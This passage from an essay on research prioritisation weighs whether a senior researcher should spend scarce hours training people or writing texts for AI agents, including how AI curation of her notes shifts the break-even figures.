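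In the middle case, training first and writing later is better, provided the writer can still remember what she meant to write. Publishing the text a year later loses only 5% of the labour that could have used it, because most of that labour comes later, while starting the training a year later loses a quarter of the trainee's productive years. In the short case, delaying either by a year makes it worthless.

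*You should delay engineering-heavy research* makes a similar point about experiments. AI systems will make many projects much easier to carry out, so deciding which ones benefit from being done now has become a research skill of its own.

More money doesn't remove this competition. Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than funding on short timelines, because there is so little time to start projects or train people. A donor could pay for an editor to save the researcher some writing time and a research manager to take over some meetings, but neither could supply the judgment that a text or a trainee needs from her.

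Her own research may be a better use of her time than writing or training, especially on short timelines, for which Forethought considers direct work particularly valuable. Jurkovic describes a possible period in which agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and AI companies want to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. The same senior people would then be in demand as supervisors too. He notes that someone without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies is less likely to get such a job. A trainee with a trusted reference might get one, which gives the senior researcher another reason to train people before that period begins.

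### When models do the curating

The example assumes that the researcher writes the whole text. But AI agents already survey papers for other agents, and a model can arrange her notes, summarise related work and remove repetition. Suppose these tasks would have taken 400 of her 500 hours, and models can now do them equally well. She then writes for only 100 hours, which displaces a fifth as much training, so in the middle case her text needs a gain of less than 0.02% to match the training it displaces.

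The saving doesn't help a guide of summaries, which loses most of its value once models can write the summaries themselves. But better curation makes her rough notes more likely to reach agents, because a librarian agent can find a relevant sentence in a badly organised file and copy it into the survey that the other agents read.

It may also help training. A model that can explain the literature to an agent can also explain it to the physicist who joined in 2027, so the senior researcher could spend less of each meeting on background. If that cut her time per trainee from 250 hours to 125, her 500 hours would support four trainees instead of two. The break-even gain in the middle case would then double to 0.18%, assuming a text still took her 500 hours. The comparison would stay the same only if the models improved her writing and her teaching by the same factor.
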